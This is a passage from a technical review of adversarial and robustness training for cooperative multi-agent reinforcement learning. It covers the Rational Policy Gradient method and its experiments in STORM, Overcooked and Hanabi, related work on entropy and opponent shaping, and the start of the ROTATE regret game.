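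RPG gets these terms automatically from a device called the magic box, which Foerster and other colleagues introduced in 2018 as part of a method called DiCE. For an action $a$ with probability $p(a)$,

$$\square(a)=\exp\left[\log p(a)-\mathrm{stop}(\log p(a))\right],$$

where "stop" tells the software to treat the value as a constant when it differentiates. The box always equals 1, so multiplying a reward by it changes nothing. Its derivative is $\square(a)\nabla\log p(a)$, which still contains the box, so every further differentiation produces the terms that an ordinary loss would lose. RPG applies the box to the manipulator's actions as well as the adversary's.

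The original DiCE used raw sampled rewards, which makes second derivatives very noisy. Farquhar, Whiteson and Foerster (2019), in *Loaded DiCE*, replaced them with advantages $A_t$, which measure how much better an action is than the policy's average in the same state:

$$J=\sum_t\gamma^t\left[\square(a_{\le t})-\square(a_{<t})\right]A_t.$$

Here $\gamma$ discounts later steps, and $\square(a_{\le t})$ is the product of the boxes for all actions up to step $t$. The parameter $\lambda$ gradually reduces the influence of earlier actions. At $\lambda=1$ the estimate is unbiased as long as the advantages are, and smaller values add some bias but reduce noise. Lauffer and colleagues use 0.95 in matrix games and 0.99 elsewhere, which keeps most of the influence of earlier actions and much of the noise it brings.

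### A step in the cooperative game

The cooperative matrix game from the previous section shows how the manipulator steers. In that game, C earns 1 with A, D earns 1 with B, and E makes both players lose a point. In this example, the trained agent always plays A, and the adversary starts with equal probabilities for C, D and E. The adversary's parameters are three numbers called logits, all 0 at first, and the probability of each action is proportional to the exponential of its logit (the softmax rule).

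If the manipulator plays A with probability $m$, the three actions earn the adversary $m$, $1-m$ and $-1$, which average 0. Under the softmax rule, the gradient for each logit is the action's probability times the difference between its reward and the average. After one step of size 1, the logits are

$$\left(\frac m3,\;\frac{1-m}3,\;-\frac13\right).$$

The table shows what the updated adversary does and the return the trained agent gets with it. In the last row, an unrestricted adversary takes one step along the gradient that lowers the trained agent's return.

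| Adversary's training | C | D | E | Return for A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 33% | 33% | 33% | 0 |
| Manipulator plays A | 45% | 32% | 23% | 0.22 |
| Manipulator plays A and B equally | 38% | 38% | 23% | 0.15 |
| Manipulator plays B | 32% | 45% | 23% | 0.09 |
| Unrestricted | 23% | 32% | 45% | −0.22 |

The manipulator does best by playing B, which steers the adversary towards D. Whichever row the manipulator plays, the adversary plays E less often, because E is its worst action against both rows. This is also why the trained agent's return rises at first in all three cases. If the manipulator keeps playing B, the adversary eventually plays D almost all the time, and the return falls back towards 0.

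RPG computes the slope of the trained agent's return with respect to $m$ instead of trying out each option in this way. When the manipulator plays A and B equally, the slope is about 0.13, so the manipulator lowers $m$. If the manipulator also uses softmax logits and a step size of 1, $m$ falls only from 0.5 to 0.484. The manipulator's influence is weak because it acts through another agent's learning.

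Lauffer and colleagues report that the manipulator often needs a much higher learning rate than the base agents. Its rate was 80 times as high in STORM, a grid game in which two agents collect coloured coins and score by matching them, and five times as high in Overcooked. But the two rates were equal in the matrix games, and in Hanabi the manipulator's rate was half the base agents'. The researchers also sometimes take larger steps in the lookahead than in the real update, ten times as large in the matrix games and four times as large in STORM. This lets the manipulator look further ahead without computing extra lookahead steps.

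### Partner-play regularization

An adversary can be a best response to its manipulator and still play poorly with the trained agent. For example, if the manipulator always stays in one half of a kitchen, the adversary never learns what to do in the other half. The manipulator could then lower the trained agent's return by keeping the adversary inexperienced, which would reveal nothing about the trained agent's weaknesses.

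To prevent this, Lauffer and colleagues add a small share $\epsilon$ of play with the agents that the adversary will meet in the original game. They call this partner-play regularization. The adversary now maximises

$$(1-\epsilon)\,U_2(\mu,\sigma)+\epsilon\,U_2(\pi,\sigma).$$

This is its expected return with a partner that tosses a weighted coin before each game and then plays throughout like either the manipulator or the trained agent. So the adversary becomes a best response to a mixture of the two. In a game with several steps, this partner has to remember the toss, but the formal constraint covers only policies without memory. The adversary still can't be strictly dominated, because a dominating policy would earn more with both the manipulator and the trained agent.

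Partner-play also helps with the indifference loophole, although Lauffer and colleagues don't give this as a reason for it. Add the useless row Q, where every action earns −1. If the manipulator plays Q and the trained agent plays A, the adversary earns

$$-1+2\epsilon\text{ with C},\qquad -1+\epsilon\text{ with D},\qquad -1\text{ with E}.$$

Without partner-play, all three actions tie, so E is a best response. Any positive $\epsilon$ breaks the tie in favour of C, which is the best action with the trained agent.

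The learning algorithm gives some protection because a tie produces no gradient, so it doesn't push the adversary towards E, but it doesn't push the adversary away from E either. In the worked example, a manipulator that played Q would leave the adversary choosing E a third of the time. The trained agent would then earn 0, less than the 0.09 it earns when the manipulator plays B, so with a lookahead of one step the manipulator does better by stopping the adversary from learning. Partner-play keeps the adversary learning, but only in proportion to $\epsilon$.

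Ties can remain under partner-play if the trained agent also makes the adversary's choice irrelevant. For example, in a kitchen that needs two cooks, a trained agent that hasn't yet learned to cook earns 0 with every adversary. A small $\epsilon$ also fails when sabotage is strictly the best reply to a strange partner, such as one that plays the disastrous row Z from the previous section. If the trained agent plays A, E remains the best response to a manipulator that plays Z as long as $\epsilon$ is below one third.

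A large $\epsilon$ causes the opposite problem. Without rows Q and Z, a manipulator that plays B gives the adversary $\epsilon$ for C and $1-\epsilon$ for D. Once $\epsilon$ exceeds one half, C is the best response whatever the manipulator does, and the adversary becomes an ordinary helpful teammate. The limit differs from game to game, but Lauffer and colleagues warn that too much partner-play removes the manipulator's influence. When they trained a diverse population, they found that $\epsilon$ values of 0.05 to 0.1 worked best for finding different strategies and 0.1 to 0.2 for making policies robust. They used 0.15 in STORM, 0.1 in Overcooked and Hanabi, and 0 in the matrix games.

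### Five variants

RPG can replace the adversary's objective in several existing algorithms. The simplest variant, AP-RPG, freezes the trained agent while the manipulator searches for an adversary that lowers the agent's return. "AP" refers to the adversarial policies that Gleave and colleagues trained against robots with frozen policies. AT-RPG (adversarial training) uses the same objective but lets the trained agent learn at the same time.

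Two more variants use regret, which requires another agent. Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, introduced the method, called PAIRED, for training agents in generated environments such as mazes. An adversary that only minimises the agent's return builds mazes whose goal nobody can reach. PAIRED therefore trains two agents in each maze, the protagonist, which is the agent to be made robust, and the antagonist. The adversary and the antagonist both maximise

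$$\text{regret}=U(\text{antagonist})-U(\text{protagonist}).$$

An impossible maze gives both agents the same return and so has zero regret. The adversary gains only from mazes that the antagonist can solve and the protagonist cannot. As the protagonist learns to solve these, the adversary has to find harder ones.

To make the regret estimate less noisy, Dennis and colleagues let both agents play each maze several times and subtract the protagonist's average return from the antagonist's best return. They also prove that if successes and failures are far enough apart in reward, and some policy succeeds wherever success is possible, minimising worst-case regret selects such a policy, which minimax training does not guarantee.

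PAIRED-RPG replaces the maze with a teammate. If the antagonist learns a best response to this teammate, the regret equals the cooperative regret defined earlier. In the A/B game, regret alone gives the adversary no reason to play E, since E lowers both the protagonist's and the antagonist's scores by one point. Regret is not enough in a longer game because a teammate, unlike a maze, which is the same for both agents, can observe whom it is playing with and sabotage only the protagonist, as with a handshake. Lauffer and colleagues therefore give the adversary a manipulator, which takes over the regret objective. PAIRED-A-RPG (PAIRED-Attack-RPG) freezes the protagonist, so it searches for the largest regret in an agent that has finished training.

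AD-RPG is the constrained version of adversarial diversity, which trains policies for high self-play and low cross-play. In AD-RPG, the manipulators optimize that objective instead, and each policy in the population must be a best response to its own manipulator. Lauffer and colleagues apply AD-RPG only to cooperative games.

| Variant | Manipulator's objective | Frozen agent | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
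| AP-RPG | lower the trained agent's return | trained agent | find a weakness |
| AT-RPG | lower the trained agent's return | none | make the agent robust |
| PAIRED-RPG | raise the regret | none | make the agent robust |
| PAIRED-A-RPG | raise the regret | protagonist | find a weakness |
| AD-RPG | raise self-play and lower cross-play | none | find diverse policies and make them robust |

In AD-RPG, every policy is both an adversary to the others and an agent to be made robust. Earlier methods usually trained such policies one after another. AD-RPG trains them all at once, so each can learn to cope with the strategies the others develop. This learning depends on partner-play, because with $\epsilon=0$ the policies would train only with their manipulators, and their losses would not reward playing well with each other. This is probably why robustness benefits from more partner-play and diversity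 from less.

### Costs and limits

RPG is slower than the methods it modifies. Lauffer and colleagues report that ordinary adversarial diversity takes about twice as long as training a single agent, because it trains two. Adding the manipulators roughly triples that time, so AD-RPG takes roughly six times as long as single-agent training. Each run took up to 24 hours on one graphics processor.

The Rational Policy Gradient paper describes the overhead as roughly linear in the number of agents. It may grow faster for AD-RPG, because AD-RPG's objective includes every pair in the population, and the number of pairs grows with the square of the population size. The robustness experiments used populations of two, which is too small to show how the overhead grows.

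The gradients are noisy because they multiply several estimates from sampled games, so training needs large batches. Lauffer and colleagues used batch sizes of 128 to 512. They used a simpler actor-critic method instead of PPO because PPO clips large changes to a policy, which might interfere with the higher-order gradients. The adversary's optimiser must also be differentiable, and optimisers that carry momentum from earlier steps may make it harder for the manipulator to estimate its influence.

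A longer lookahead can make training more stable. In the A/B game, ordinary learning tends to oscillate around the equal mixture of A and B. With enough lookahead steps, AT-RPG settled on the mixture because the manipulator could account for how the trained agent would respond to a change. In rock-paper-scissors, AT-RPG needed more than about eight lookahead steps to stabilize. Each step requires another set of games with the manipulator, so a longer lookahead takes more computation.

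Lauffer and colleagues have no proof that RPG converges to policies that satisfy the constraint. Until training converges, the adversary is still moving towards a best response, and its updates can briefly make sabotage more likely. Suppose that in the A/B game the adversary plays C 89 per cent of the time, D 10 per cent and E 1 per cent, and the manipulator switches from A to B. After one step of size 1, the probability of E rises to 1.05 per cent, although E is still the worst action. This happens because the softmax update lowers the logit of the common action C much more than that of the rare action E. The effect is tiny here and disappears as the adversary shifts to D, but the adversary might not settle if the manipulator keeps switching.

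Researchers can test how closely a finished adversary meets the constraint by freezing the manipulator, training a new partner for it, and comparing the new partner's return with the adversary's. If the new partner gets a higher return, the adversary is not a best response to that manipulator, though it could still be one to some other policy. If the new partner does not get a higher return, this does not prove that the adversary is a best response, because a better learner might have done so.

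### Whether newer shaping methods would help

Much later work on opponent shaping tries to fix LOLA. *Stable Opponent Shaping in Differentiable Games* (2018) traces LOLA's instability to agents updating their policies on the assumption that their opponents will adapt to them. RPG could have a similar problem when several manipulators train at once, because each predicts how the base agents will learn but not how the other manipulators will change.

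*Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025) lists three limitations of LOLA: it requires knowledge of the opponent's learning rule, it looks only one update ahead, and its higher-order derivatives have high variance. The first hardly matters in RPG, and a longer lookahead addresses the second, but the high variance remains.

Some methods avoid differentiating through the adversary's learning. M-FOS (Lu and colleagues, 2022) treats each of the opponent's updates as one step in a longer game and learns by trial and error which behaviour earns more reward after those updates. SHAPER simplifies this to a single network with memory. Lauffer and colleagues name both as possible ways to make RPG more efficient.

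*Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (Meulemans, Kobayashi et al., 2024) gives an unbiased estimator of this kind, called COALA-PG. An opponent usually learns from a batch of $B$ games at a time, so a single action changes only about $1/B$ of the opponent's update, but that update affects all $B$ of the following games. COALA-PG therefore credits each action with the later returns averaged over the batch, and adds up the contributions from all the games. Meulemans and colleagues show that M-FOS gives the current game too much weight and so loses much of the shaping signal.

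The approach suits a manipulator, whose objective depends only on what happens after the adversary updates. But Meulemans and colleagues report gains over earlier methods that also learn from samples alone, so their results don't show that COALA-PG would need fewer games than Loaded DiCE.

Advantage Alignment is cheaper still. Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *Advantage Alignment Algorithms*, assume that the opponent chooses actions in proportion to the exponential of their expected return. The shaping term then reduces to an extra weight on each of the agent's actions,

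$$\left(\sum_{k<t}\gamma^{t-k}A^1_k\right)A^2_t,$$

where $A^1$ and $A^2$ are the two players' advantages. If the agent's recent actions have gone well for it, it becomes more likely to repeat actions that benefit the opponent. This requires no simulated updates or second derivatives, and it works with PPO. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) chose the method for language models partly because it scales well.

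RPG could not use this formula as it stands, because Duque and colleagues derive it for an agent that plays with the opponent it shapes and collects its reward in the same game. A manipulator's objective depends on a different game between two other agents. Advantage Alignment may also be hard to reproduce. Lee, Wang and colleagues tried to reproduce earlier results before running a tournament in *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games* (2026), and they excluded Advantage Alignment because it failed their checks.

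Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) dropped explicit shaping in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*. They trained agents with varied partners until the agents could adapt to a new one within a single game. Another agent could then exploit this adaptation using ordinary reinforcement learning. A manipulator could easily steer an adversary of this sort, but the effect would probably not last, because the adversary would start adapting again in its next game, with the trained agent.

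Lauffer and colleagues also point to recent progress in computing gradients through whole training runs. *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (2025) reduces the compute these gradients require, but they still take considerably more compute than one training run and work only if training is smooth, meaning that small changes to the setup have predictable effects. Training may not be smooth when two agents keep reacting to each other. Lee and colleagues warn that gradients through long chains of updates can explode, especially when they also pass through another player's learning.

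Their own method adds random noise to an agent's updates and reinforces the changes that lead to higher returns. Applying it to RPG would mean perturbing the manipulator, letting the adversary learn from each version, and keeping the changes that hurt the trained agent most. This would avoid differentiating through the adversary's learning, but each manipulator update would require several adversary updates. The evidence for the method comes mainly from repeated games with two actions per player. In a larger grid game, it learned an update rule almost the same as ordinary policy gradient and did no shaping.

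## What the Rational Policy Gradient experiments found

Lauffer and colleagues tested RPG in small matrix games, the coin-collecting game STORM, several Overcooked kitchens and a reduced version of Hanabi. The experiments give good evidence that RPG prevents obvious sabotage. The evidence that it makes agents robust is weaker, partly because one of the attacks used to measure robustness didn't work well.

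### The games and the baselines

In STORM, two agents move around a grid and pick up green and red coins. Each sees only a five-by-five area in front of it. When they are close together, they can interact, and the game draws one coin at random from each agent's collection. Both get 1 point if the colours match and 0 if they don't. Collecting only green and collecting only red both work as conventions, but an agent that follows one scores nothing with a partner that follows the other.

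For the attack experiments, Lauffer and colleagues used "unobserved STORM", where agents can't see their partner's position, to rule out strategies that react to the partner. They used two smaller versions of Hanabi, one with three colours and three ranks of card and one with four of each, instead of the usual five.

The experiments compared RPG with self-play, CoMeDi and the unconstrained versions of the algorithms that RPG modifies: AP (a trained attack on a frozen agent), AT (adversarial training), PAIRED and AD (adversarial diversity). All the baseline results come from the researchers' own runs.

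### Attacks on frozen agents in STORM

Lauffer and colleagues froze agents from seven training methods and trained three kinds of adversary against them. AP adversaries have no constraint. AP-RPG tries to lower the agent's return and PAIRED-A-RPG tries to raise its regret, both under the best-response constraint. The table gives the average rewards:

| Trained agent | End of training | AP | AP-RPG | PAIRED-A-RPG |
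|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 0.98 | 0 | 0.96 | 0.16 |
| AD | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| AD-RPG | 0.98 | 0 | 0.96 | 0.25 |
| AT | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| AT-RPG | 0.65 | 0 | 0.88 | 0.72 |
| PAIRED | 0.13 | 0 | 0.42 | 0.50 |
| PAIRED-RPG | 0.93 | 0 | 0.85 | 0.84 |

The AP adversary reduced every agent's score to 0 by collecting no coins. It would do the same to a perfect agent, so scores against it don't measure robustness.

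The AT and AD agents scored 0 against every attack because they had never learned to play. Lauffer and colleagues attribute this to self-sabotage during training. That explanation fits AT, whose adversary gains by refusing to cooperate, but fits AD less well. AD's objective in these experiments is the self-play score minus a quarter of the cross-play score. Two pairs that collect different colours would score close to the maximum on this objective without any sabotage, while pairs that collect nothing score 0. AD training probably failed for some other reason, which makes AD a poor baseline here.

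PAIRED-A-RPG found a weakness in the self-play agent that cut its reward from 0.98 to 0.16. AD-RPG did little better, at 0.25, probably because it trains its policies to specialise in different colours, and an agent that can't see its partner has little chance to adapt. The agents trained against a constrained adversary scored much higher, with 0.72 for AT-RPG and 0.84 for PAIRED-RPG.

AP-RPG, however, left the self-play agent at 0.96. On its own, that score would suggest a very robust agent. But PAIRED-A-RPG found a partner with whom the same agent scores 0.16. If that partner satisfies the best-response constraint, then

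$$W_R(\pi_{\text{self-play}})\le 0.16,$$

where $R$ is the class of admissible adversaries. AP-RPG searches the same class, and its only aim is to lower the return, so a perfect AP-RPG attack would have left the agent with 0.16 or less. The 0.96 shows that the attack was weak. Lauffer and colleagues acknowledge in a caption that AP-RPG finds weaknesses inconsistently.

The paper doesn't explain why the regret-based attack works better. One possible reason is that an untrained adversary can't yet match coins, so the frozen agent's return starts near 0. AP-RPG's manipulator then has nothing to lower, while partner-play is already training the adversary to match the frozen agent. Under PAIRED-A-RPG, regret also starts near 0, but the manipulator can raise it by training the adversary to collect a colour that the antagonist collects and the frozen agent doesn't.

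The scores for AT-RPG and PAIRED-RPG are also upper bounds, and they may be well above the true worst case. An agent that can't react to its partner and presents a green coin with probability $p$ scores $p$ with a partner who collects only green and $1-p$ with one who collects only red, so its worst case is at most 0.5. Both partners satisfy the constraint, since each is a best response to someone who collects the same colour. The scores of 0.72 and 0.84 exceed this limit. Either the attacks failed to find a more damaging partner, or the agents could avoid the limit. They might, for example, have interacted repeatedly until the coins matched, or worked out from the missing coins which colour their partner was taking.

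The AT-RPG agent scored 0.65 in training, lower than in either later attack, so the training adversary may have been harder to play with than the new ones. The table has no error ranges. It shows that the attack that broke the self-play agent did far less damage to the AT-RPG and PAIRED-RPG agents, but it doesn't establish how low their returns could go.

### A cook who walks the other way

The clearest example of a useful attack comes from the Cramped Room in Overcooked. A self-play agent scored 240 with its training partner. The unconstrained AP adversary held it to 0 by standing in front of the plate dispenser. The AP-RPG adversary cooked, but it moved around the kitchen counterclockwise, whereas the self-play agent expected both cooks to move clockwise. Each waited for the other to get out of the way, and the score fell to 4.6. (The project page by Lauffer and colleagues gives it as zero.)

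Training could fix the weakness this attack reveals, since an agent could learn to step aside or follow its partner's direction, but no agent can learn to serve soup without plates.

It is less certain whether the adversary satisfies the formal constraint. Moving counterclockwise is a sensible way to work with a partner who does the same, and refusing to give way does not lower the score with a partner who always gives way. But Lauffer and colleagues report only the adversary's score with the frozen agent. To check the constraint, they would also need its score with its manipulator and the score of a newly trained partner for that manipulator.

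### Diversity and sabotage

The Cramped Room also provides the main comparison between AD-RPG and earlier diversity methods:

| Method | Self-play | Cross-play |
|---|---|---|
| CoMeDi | 220 | 2 |
| AD | 240 | 1.25 |
| AD-RPG | 240 | 240 |

In the recorded games, CoMeDi and AD agents block the plate dispenser when they detect cross-play with an unfamiliar partner. This makes the two methods appear to have found incompatible ways of cooking. The AD-RPG agents cook equally well with familiar and unfamiliar partners. Lauffer and colleagues conclude that AD-RPG avoids sabotage and that there is very little genuine diversity in how agents can cook in this kitchen.

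The second conclusion is hard to reconcile with the counterclockwise strategy that AP-RPG found in the same kitchen. Lauffer and colleagues call that strategy rational, yet it was almost completely incompatible with a self-play agent. The Cramped Room therefore seems to have at least two conventions, one for each direction. AD-RPG's cross-play score of 240 could mean that both its policies use the same convention, or that each has learned to work with both conventions. Either would be good for robustness, but neither would show that the kitchen has only one good strategy.

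STORM is a better test of diversity because it has two obvious conventions. In the original version, where agents can see each other, AD-RPG's two policies began to collect different colours after about 10,000 episodes. Their cross-play reward fell but never reached 0. When paired, each policy first picked up its usual colour, then collected a matching coin for a partial reward. CoMeDi's cross-play reward fell to 0 in the same game.

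A score of 0 could simply mean that CoMeDi's agents were slow to adapt, so Lauffer and colleagues added a square where both agents lose 0.1 points for every step that either of them stands on it. No agent has a good reason to go there. CoMeDi's policy learned to use the square in cross-play and received a large negative reward, while AD-RPG's policies avoided it in both self-play and cross-play. CoMeDi's use of the square is stronger evidence of deliberate sabotage than a low cross-play score.

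This evidence still comes from one implementation of CoMeDi. The balance-beam experiment showed that CoMeDi's behaviour depends heavily on the weight it gives to mixed-play, and the RPG paper's table of hyperparameters doesn't include that weight. Loo and colleagues also ran CoMeDi in Overcooked, and their agents kept about 30 per cent of their self-play score in cross-play, compared with 1 per cent in the RPG paper's Cramped Room experiment. The two results come from different kitchens, but the gap is large enough that an independent comparison would be worthwhile.

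### The cross-play grids

To test robustness more broadly, Lauffer and colleagues trained five runs of each of four methods and paired all the resulting agents, with 1,000 games for each pairing. The methods were AD, AD-RPG, and self-play with entropy regularization of either 0.01 or 0.05, which rewards an agent for varying its actions. AD and AD-RPG train two policies per run, so each grid has 30 rows and 30 columns.

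In the Cramped Room and Forced Coordination, self-play agents often worked well with others trained the same way, especially at the higher entropy level. They did much worse with agents trained by other methods, often scoring close to 0. In Forced Coordination, the low-entropy and high-entropy agents were completely incompatible, although their training differed in only one setting.

In Forced Coordination, AD-RPG agents did nearly perfectly with every kind of partner when they played the cook who receives the onions, but not when they played the cook who passes them. The receiver has to adapt to wherever the passer leaves the onions. AD-RPG agents could do this, while the other agents could handle only one way of passing. The passer's score depends on how well the receiver adapts, so an AD-RPG agent in that role can't guarantee a good score.

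The Coordination Ring and Counter Circuit allow more strategies. Self-play agents had very low cross-play scores there at both entropy levels. Cross-play scores between agents from different AD-RPG runs were much higher and rarely close to 0.

AD-RPG's advantage was less clear in Hanabi. High-entropy self-play did much better there than low-entropy self-play, and the project page describes AD-RPG's results as comparable or stronger. High-entropy self-play also takes far less compute to train.

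### Entropy as a rival explanation

Lauffer and colleagues were somewhat surprised that high entropy helped in Hanabi, and suggested that their reduced game or their agents' lack of memory might be responsible. Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2025), in *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs*, followed up this result. At each step, an agent's training update includes a bonus of

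$$-\alpha\sum_a\pi(a)\log\pi(a),$$

which is largest when every action is equally likely. The entropy coefficient $\alpha$ sets the size of the bonus.

The effect is easiest to see in a common-payoff game they use as an example:

| | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 2 | −2 | 1 |
| **2** | −2 | 2 | 1 |
| **3** | 1 | 1 | 1 |

In ordinary self-play, some pairs settle on action 1 and others on action 2. Each pair earns 2, but a player who takes action 1 earns −2 with a partner who takes action 2. A large bonus keeps both players from committing to 1 or 2, which makes action 3 the best choice. The switch to action 3 happens at a bonus coefficient between 1.0 and 1.2. The trained policy is still partly random, so Forkel and colleagues then make it always take its most probable action. Players from any two pairs now earn 1 together. Worst-case training under the best-response constraint would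 also choose action 3, since no other policy guarantees 1 with all admissible partners.

Forkel and colleagues trained agents with memory in full two-player Hanabi. With a coefficient of 0.01, the agents scored 24.51 points in self-play and 15.45 in cross-play. With a coefficient of 0.05, they scored 24.48 and 24.45. The benefit therefore doesn't depend on a smaller game. It also doesn't come from a lack of memory, because memoryless agents needed much higher coefficients to become compatible.

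These results make the self-play baseline in the RPG experiments look rather weak. In Overcooked, Forkel and colleagues found that cross-play could keep improving as the coefficient rose to 0.50, ten times the highest value that Lauffer and colleagues tried. Better-tuned self-play might have narrowed AD-RPG's lead in the Coordination Ring and Counter Circuit, but by how much is unclear because Forkel and colleagues used a different learning algorithm and removed the randomness after training.

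High entropy also has limits. In Yokai, a cooperative memory game, self-play and cross-play scores matched only when the entropy coefficient was so high that the agents could hardly learn. Agents can also be compatible across training runs without being robust. In the RPG grids, high-entropy agents often played well with each other but failed with all other agents.

### Unfamiliar situations in Overcooked

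Another possible explanation for AD-RPG's success is that its agents encounter more situations during training. Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025) argue in *OvercookedV2* that most cross-play failures in Overcooked happen because agents end up in situations they have never seen, and only a minority because their conventions conflict.

They trained ten self-play agents, recorded games between them and saved every tenth state. Each agent then continued training with its usual partner, but its games started from these saved states. They repeated this ten times during training. No agent ever trained with an unfamiliar partner, so the agents couldn't agree on a shared convention. The scores in the four kitchens from the RPG grids were:

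| Kitchen | Self-play | Cross-play | Self-play with saved states | Cross-play with saved states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 259 | 257 | 259 | 255 |
| Forced Coordination | 199 | 138 | 200 | 193 |
| Coordination Ring | 214 | 96 | 269 | 198 |
| Counter Circuit | 163 | 59 | 184 | 140 |

The saved states more than doubled cross-play scores in the Coordination Ring and Counter Circuit, but these scores remained 71 and 44 points below self-play, respectively. In Forced Coordination, the saved states almost closed the gap. Gessler and colleagues conclude that Overcooked is unsuitable for testing coordination with strangers. That seems too strong for the Coordination Ring, where agents still scored about a quarter less with a new partner than in self-play.

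AD-RPG agents train with manipulators and with another policy in their population, which exposes them to many states that self-play never reaches. The RPG experiments include no baseline that broadens the range of training states without using an adversary, so they can't show how much of the gain comes from the best-response constraint and how much from more varied training.

The Cramped Room scores also illustrate how cross-play can miss a weakness that every training run shares. Gessler and colleagues' ordinary self-play agents scored 257 with each other, which looks almost perfect. Yet in the same kitchen, a different self-play agent, from Lauffer and colleagues, scored 4.6 when paired with the counterclockwise cook. If all the agents walk clockwise, pairing them with each other won't reveal that they can't cope with a cook who walks counterclockwise.

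### How much cross-play between runs can show

Wolski and colleagues found that agents did about as well with partners from other variants of Other-Play as with partners from their own variant, which supports the usual test of pairing agents from different runs of the same program. They trained eight runs of each variant on Yokai. The variants differed in network type, number of layers, learning-rate schedule, entropy coefficient and other details that separate teams might choose differently.

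The average score had a 95 per cent confidence interval of 4.61 to 5.17 for pairs from the same variant and 4.75 to 4.94 for pairs from different variants. These intervals are too wide to rule out a gap of a few tenths of a point between the two groups.

Its relevance to RPG is limited because RPG's agents have no memory, and all the memoryless variants dropped out before the comparison because they played too poorly even with themselves. The RPG grids also go further by pairing agents from different algorithms.

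The small number of runs is a more serious problem. Five runs give ten possible pairs, but these pairs aren't independent, since one bad agent lowers the score of all four pairs it belongs to. Forkel and colleagues point out that the usual way of calculating error bars treats the pairs as independent, and they list the RPG paper among those that use it. The average is still unbiased, but the error bars can be wrong. Using each agent only once avoids this but leaves only two pairs from five runs. Playing 1,000 games per pair makes that pair's score precise but adds no information about what another training run would produce.

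Forkel and colleagues' results show how much this can matter. They report two cross-play scores for two-player Hanabi, 15.45 and 22.78, each from four runs with the same type of network and apparently the same settings, including an entropy coefficient of 0.01. The large differences in the RPG grids, such as scores near 0 versus near the maximum, probably reflect real differences between methods, but the smaller differences in Hanabi are much less certain.

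### Later work and missing tests

No replication of the RPG experiments appears to have been published as of October 2026, although the code is public. Forkel and colleagues followed up on the entropy result but didn't test RPG. Lauffer and colleagues offer online demonstrations where visitors can play with the trained agents, but they report no study with human partners.

Later work on cooperation with strangers uses a wider range of tests. In *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking*, Kang, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained ten runs of each method and evaluated them with other runs, held-out partners from different methods, models of human players, and real people. They compared their method with six others, but not with RPG.

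Another approach limits how badly a partner can play without requiring it to be a best response in the original game. It trains partners that lose points for entering or approaching certain "blocked" states, so each partner has to find another way to do the task. Blocking an essential state, such as the one where a cook picks up a plate, would produce a useless partner, so the algorithm estimates how much each block lowers the partners' expected return, $\Delta V$, and chooses blocks with probability proportional to $\exp(-\beta\Delta V)$. As $\beta$ rises from 0 to 1 during training, the most damaging blocks become rarer.

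In one test, four agents start in the middle of a grid and must each reach a different goal, so there are 24 ways to assign the goals. Ordinary self-play agents scored 990 with their own team and 77 with agents from other runs, while agents trained with state blocking scored 982 and 957. A best-response constraint would allow partners that follow any of the 24 assignments, so this game would be a natural test of whether AD-RPG, with a larger population, can find them all.

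## ROTATE: teammates that must remain competent in every visited state

State blocking limits how much a partner's handicap may reduce performance, but does not require that partner to be a best response to anyone. ROTATE, an algorithm by Wang and colleagues, is built on a related idea. Its adversary joins the trained agent as a teammate and tries to cause as much regret as possible, but it must remain able to do well with some partner, an ability they call competence. The method is for fully cooperative tasks, in which both players receive the same return $U$.

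### The regret game

A teammate $\sigma$ has competence of at least $K$ if its best possible partner reaches a return of $K$ with it:

$$\Pi_K=\{\sigma:\;U(\mathrm{BR}(\sigma),\sigma)\ge K\}.$$

The teammate picks a policy from this set to raise cooperative regret, and the trained agent tries to lower it:

$$\min_\pi\max_{\sigma\in\Pi_K}\left[U(\mathrm{BR}(\sigma),\sigma)-U(\pi,\sigma)\right].$$

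Regret already removes the reward for a teammate with whom every partner does equally badly. It can still favour very poor teammates, as Wang and colleagues show with a small game in which the trained agent picks the row and the teammate picks the column:

| | X | Y |
|---|---|---|
| **A** | 5 | 1 |
| **B** | 5 | 0 |

Suppose the agent plays A with probability $p$. If the teammate plays X, the agent gets 5 whatever it does, so its regret is 0. If the teammate plays Y, the agent gets $p$ on average, while the best partner would get 1, so its regret is $1-p$. Unless the agent always plays A, the teammate that maximises regret plays Y, which also gives every agent its lowest return.

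Instead of enforcing the threshold $K$ directly, Wang and colleagues add the teammate's competence to its objective with a weight $\lambda>0$:

$$\max_\sigma\left[\mathrm{CR}(\pi,\sigma)+\lambda\,U(\mathrm{BR}(\sigma),\sigma)\right].$$

Their Theorem 1 states how much competence this buys. Let $R^{\max}$ be the highest competence of any teammate and $R^{\min}$ the lowest return that any teammate can inflict on the trained agent. A teammate that maximises the objective then satisfies

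$$U(\mathrm{BR}(\sigma),\sigma)\ge\frac{\lambda R^{\max}+R^{\min}}{\lambda+1}.$$

To prove the bound, let $b$ be the teammate's return with its best partner and $u$ its return with the trained agent, so the objective is $(1+\lambda)b-u$. Regret is never negative, so the objective is at least $\lambda R^{\max}$ for the most competent teammate. The maximising teammate must do at least as well on the objective, so $(1+\lambda)b\ge\lambda R^{\max}+u$, and $u$ is at least $R^{\min}$.

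In the X/Y game, let the trained agent always play B. Then $R^{\max}=5$ and $R^{\min}=0$, and the theorem guarantees a competence of $5\lambda/(\lambda+1)$. The teammate's objective is $5\lambda$ if it plays X and $1+\lambda$ if it plays Y, so it prefers Y when $\lambda$ is below 0.25. At 0.25 the guarantee is 1, which is the competence of Y, so no better general bound is possible. At higher weights the guarantee is lower than the teammate's actual competence. The theorem guarantees a competence of 4 only once $\lambda$ reaches 4, but the teammate already plays X, which has a competence of 5, at any weight above 0.25.

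### Sabotage after a wrong move

This bound counts only the return from the start of the game. A teammate can satisfy it perfectly and still wreck the task as soon as its partner does something unexpected. Wang and colleagues study the problem in a game of five rounds, in which both players see everything that has happened so far. In each round both choose H, T or S and receive the same reward:

| | H | T | S |
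|---|---|---|---|
| **H** | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| **T** | 0 | 1 | −1 |
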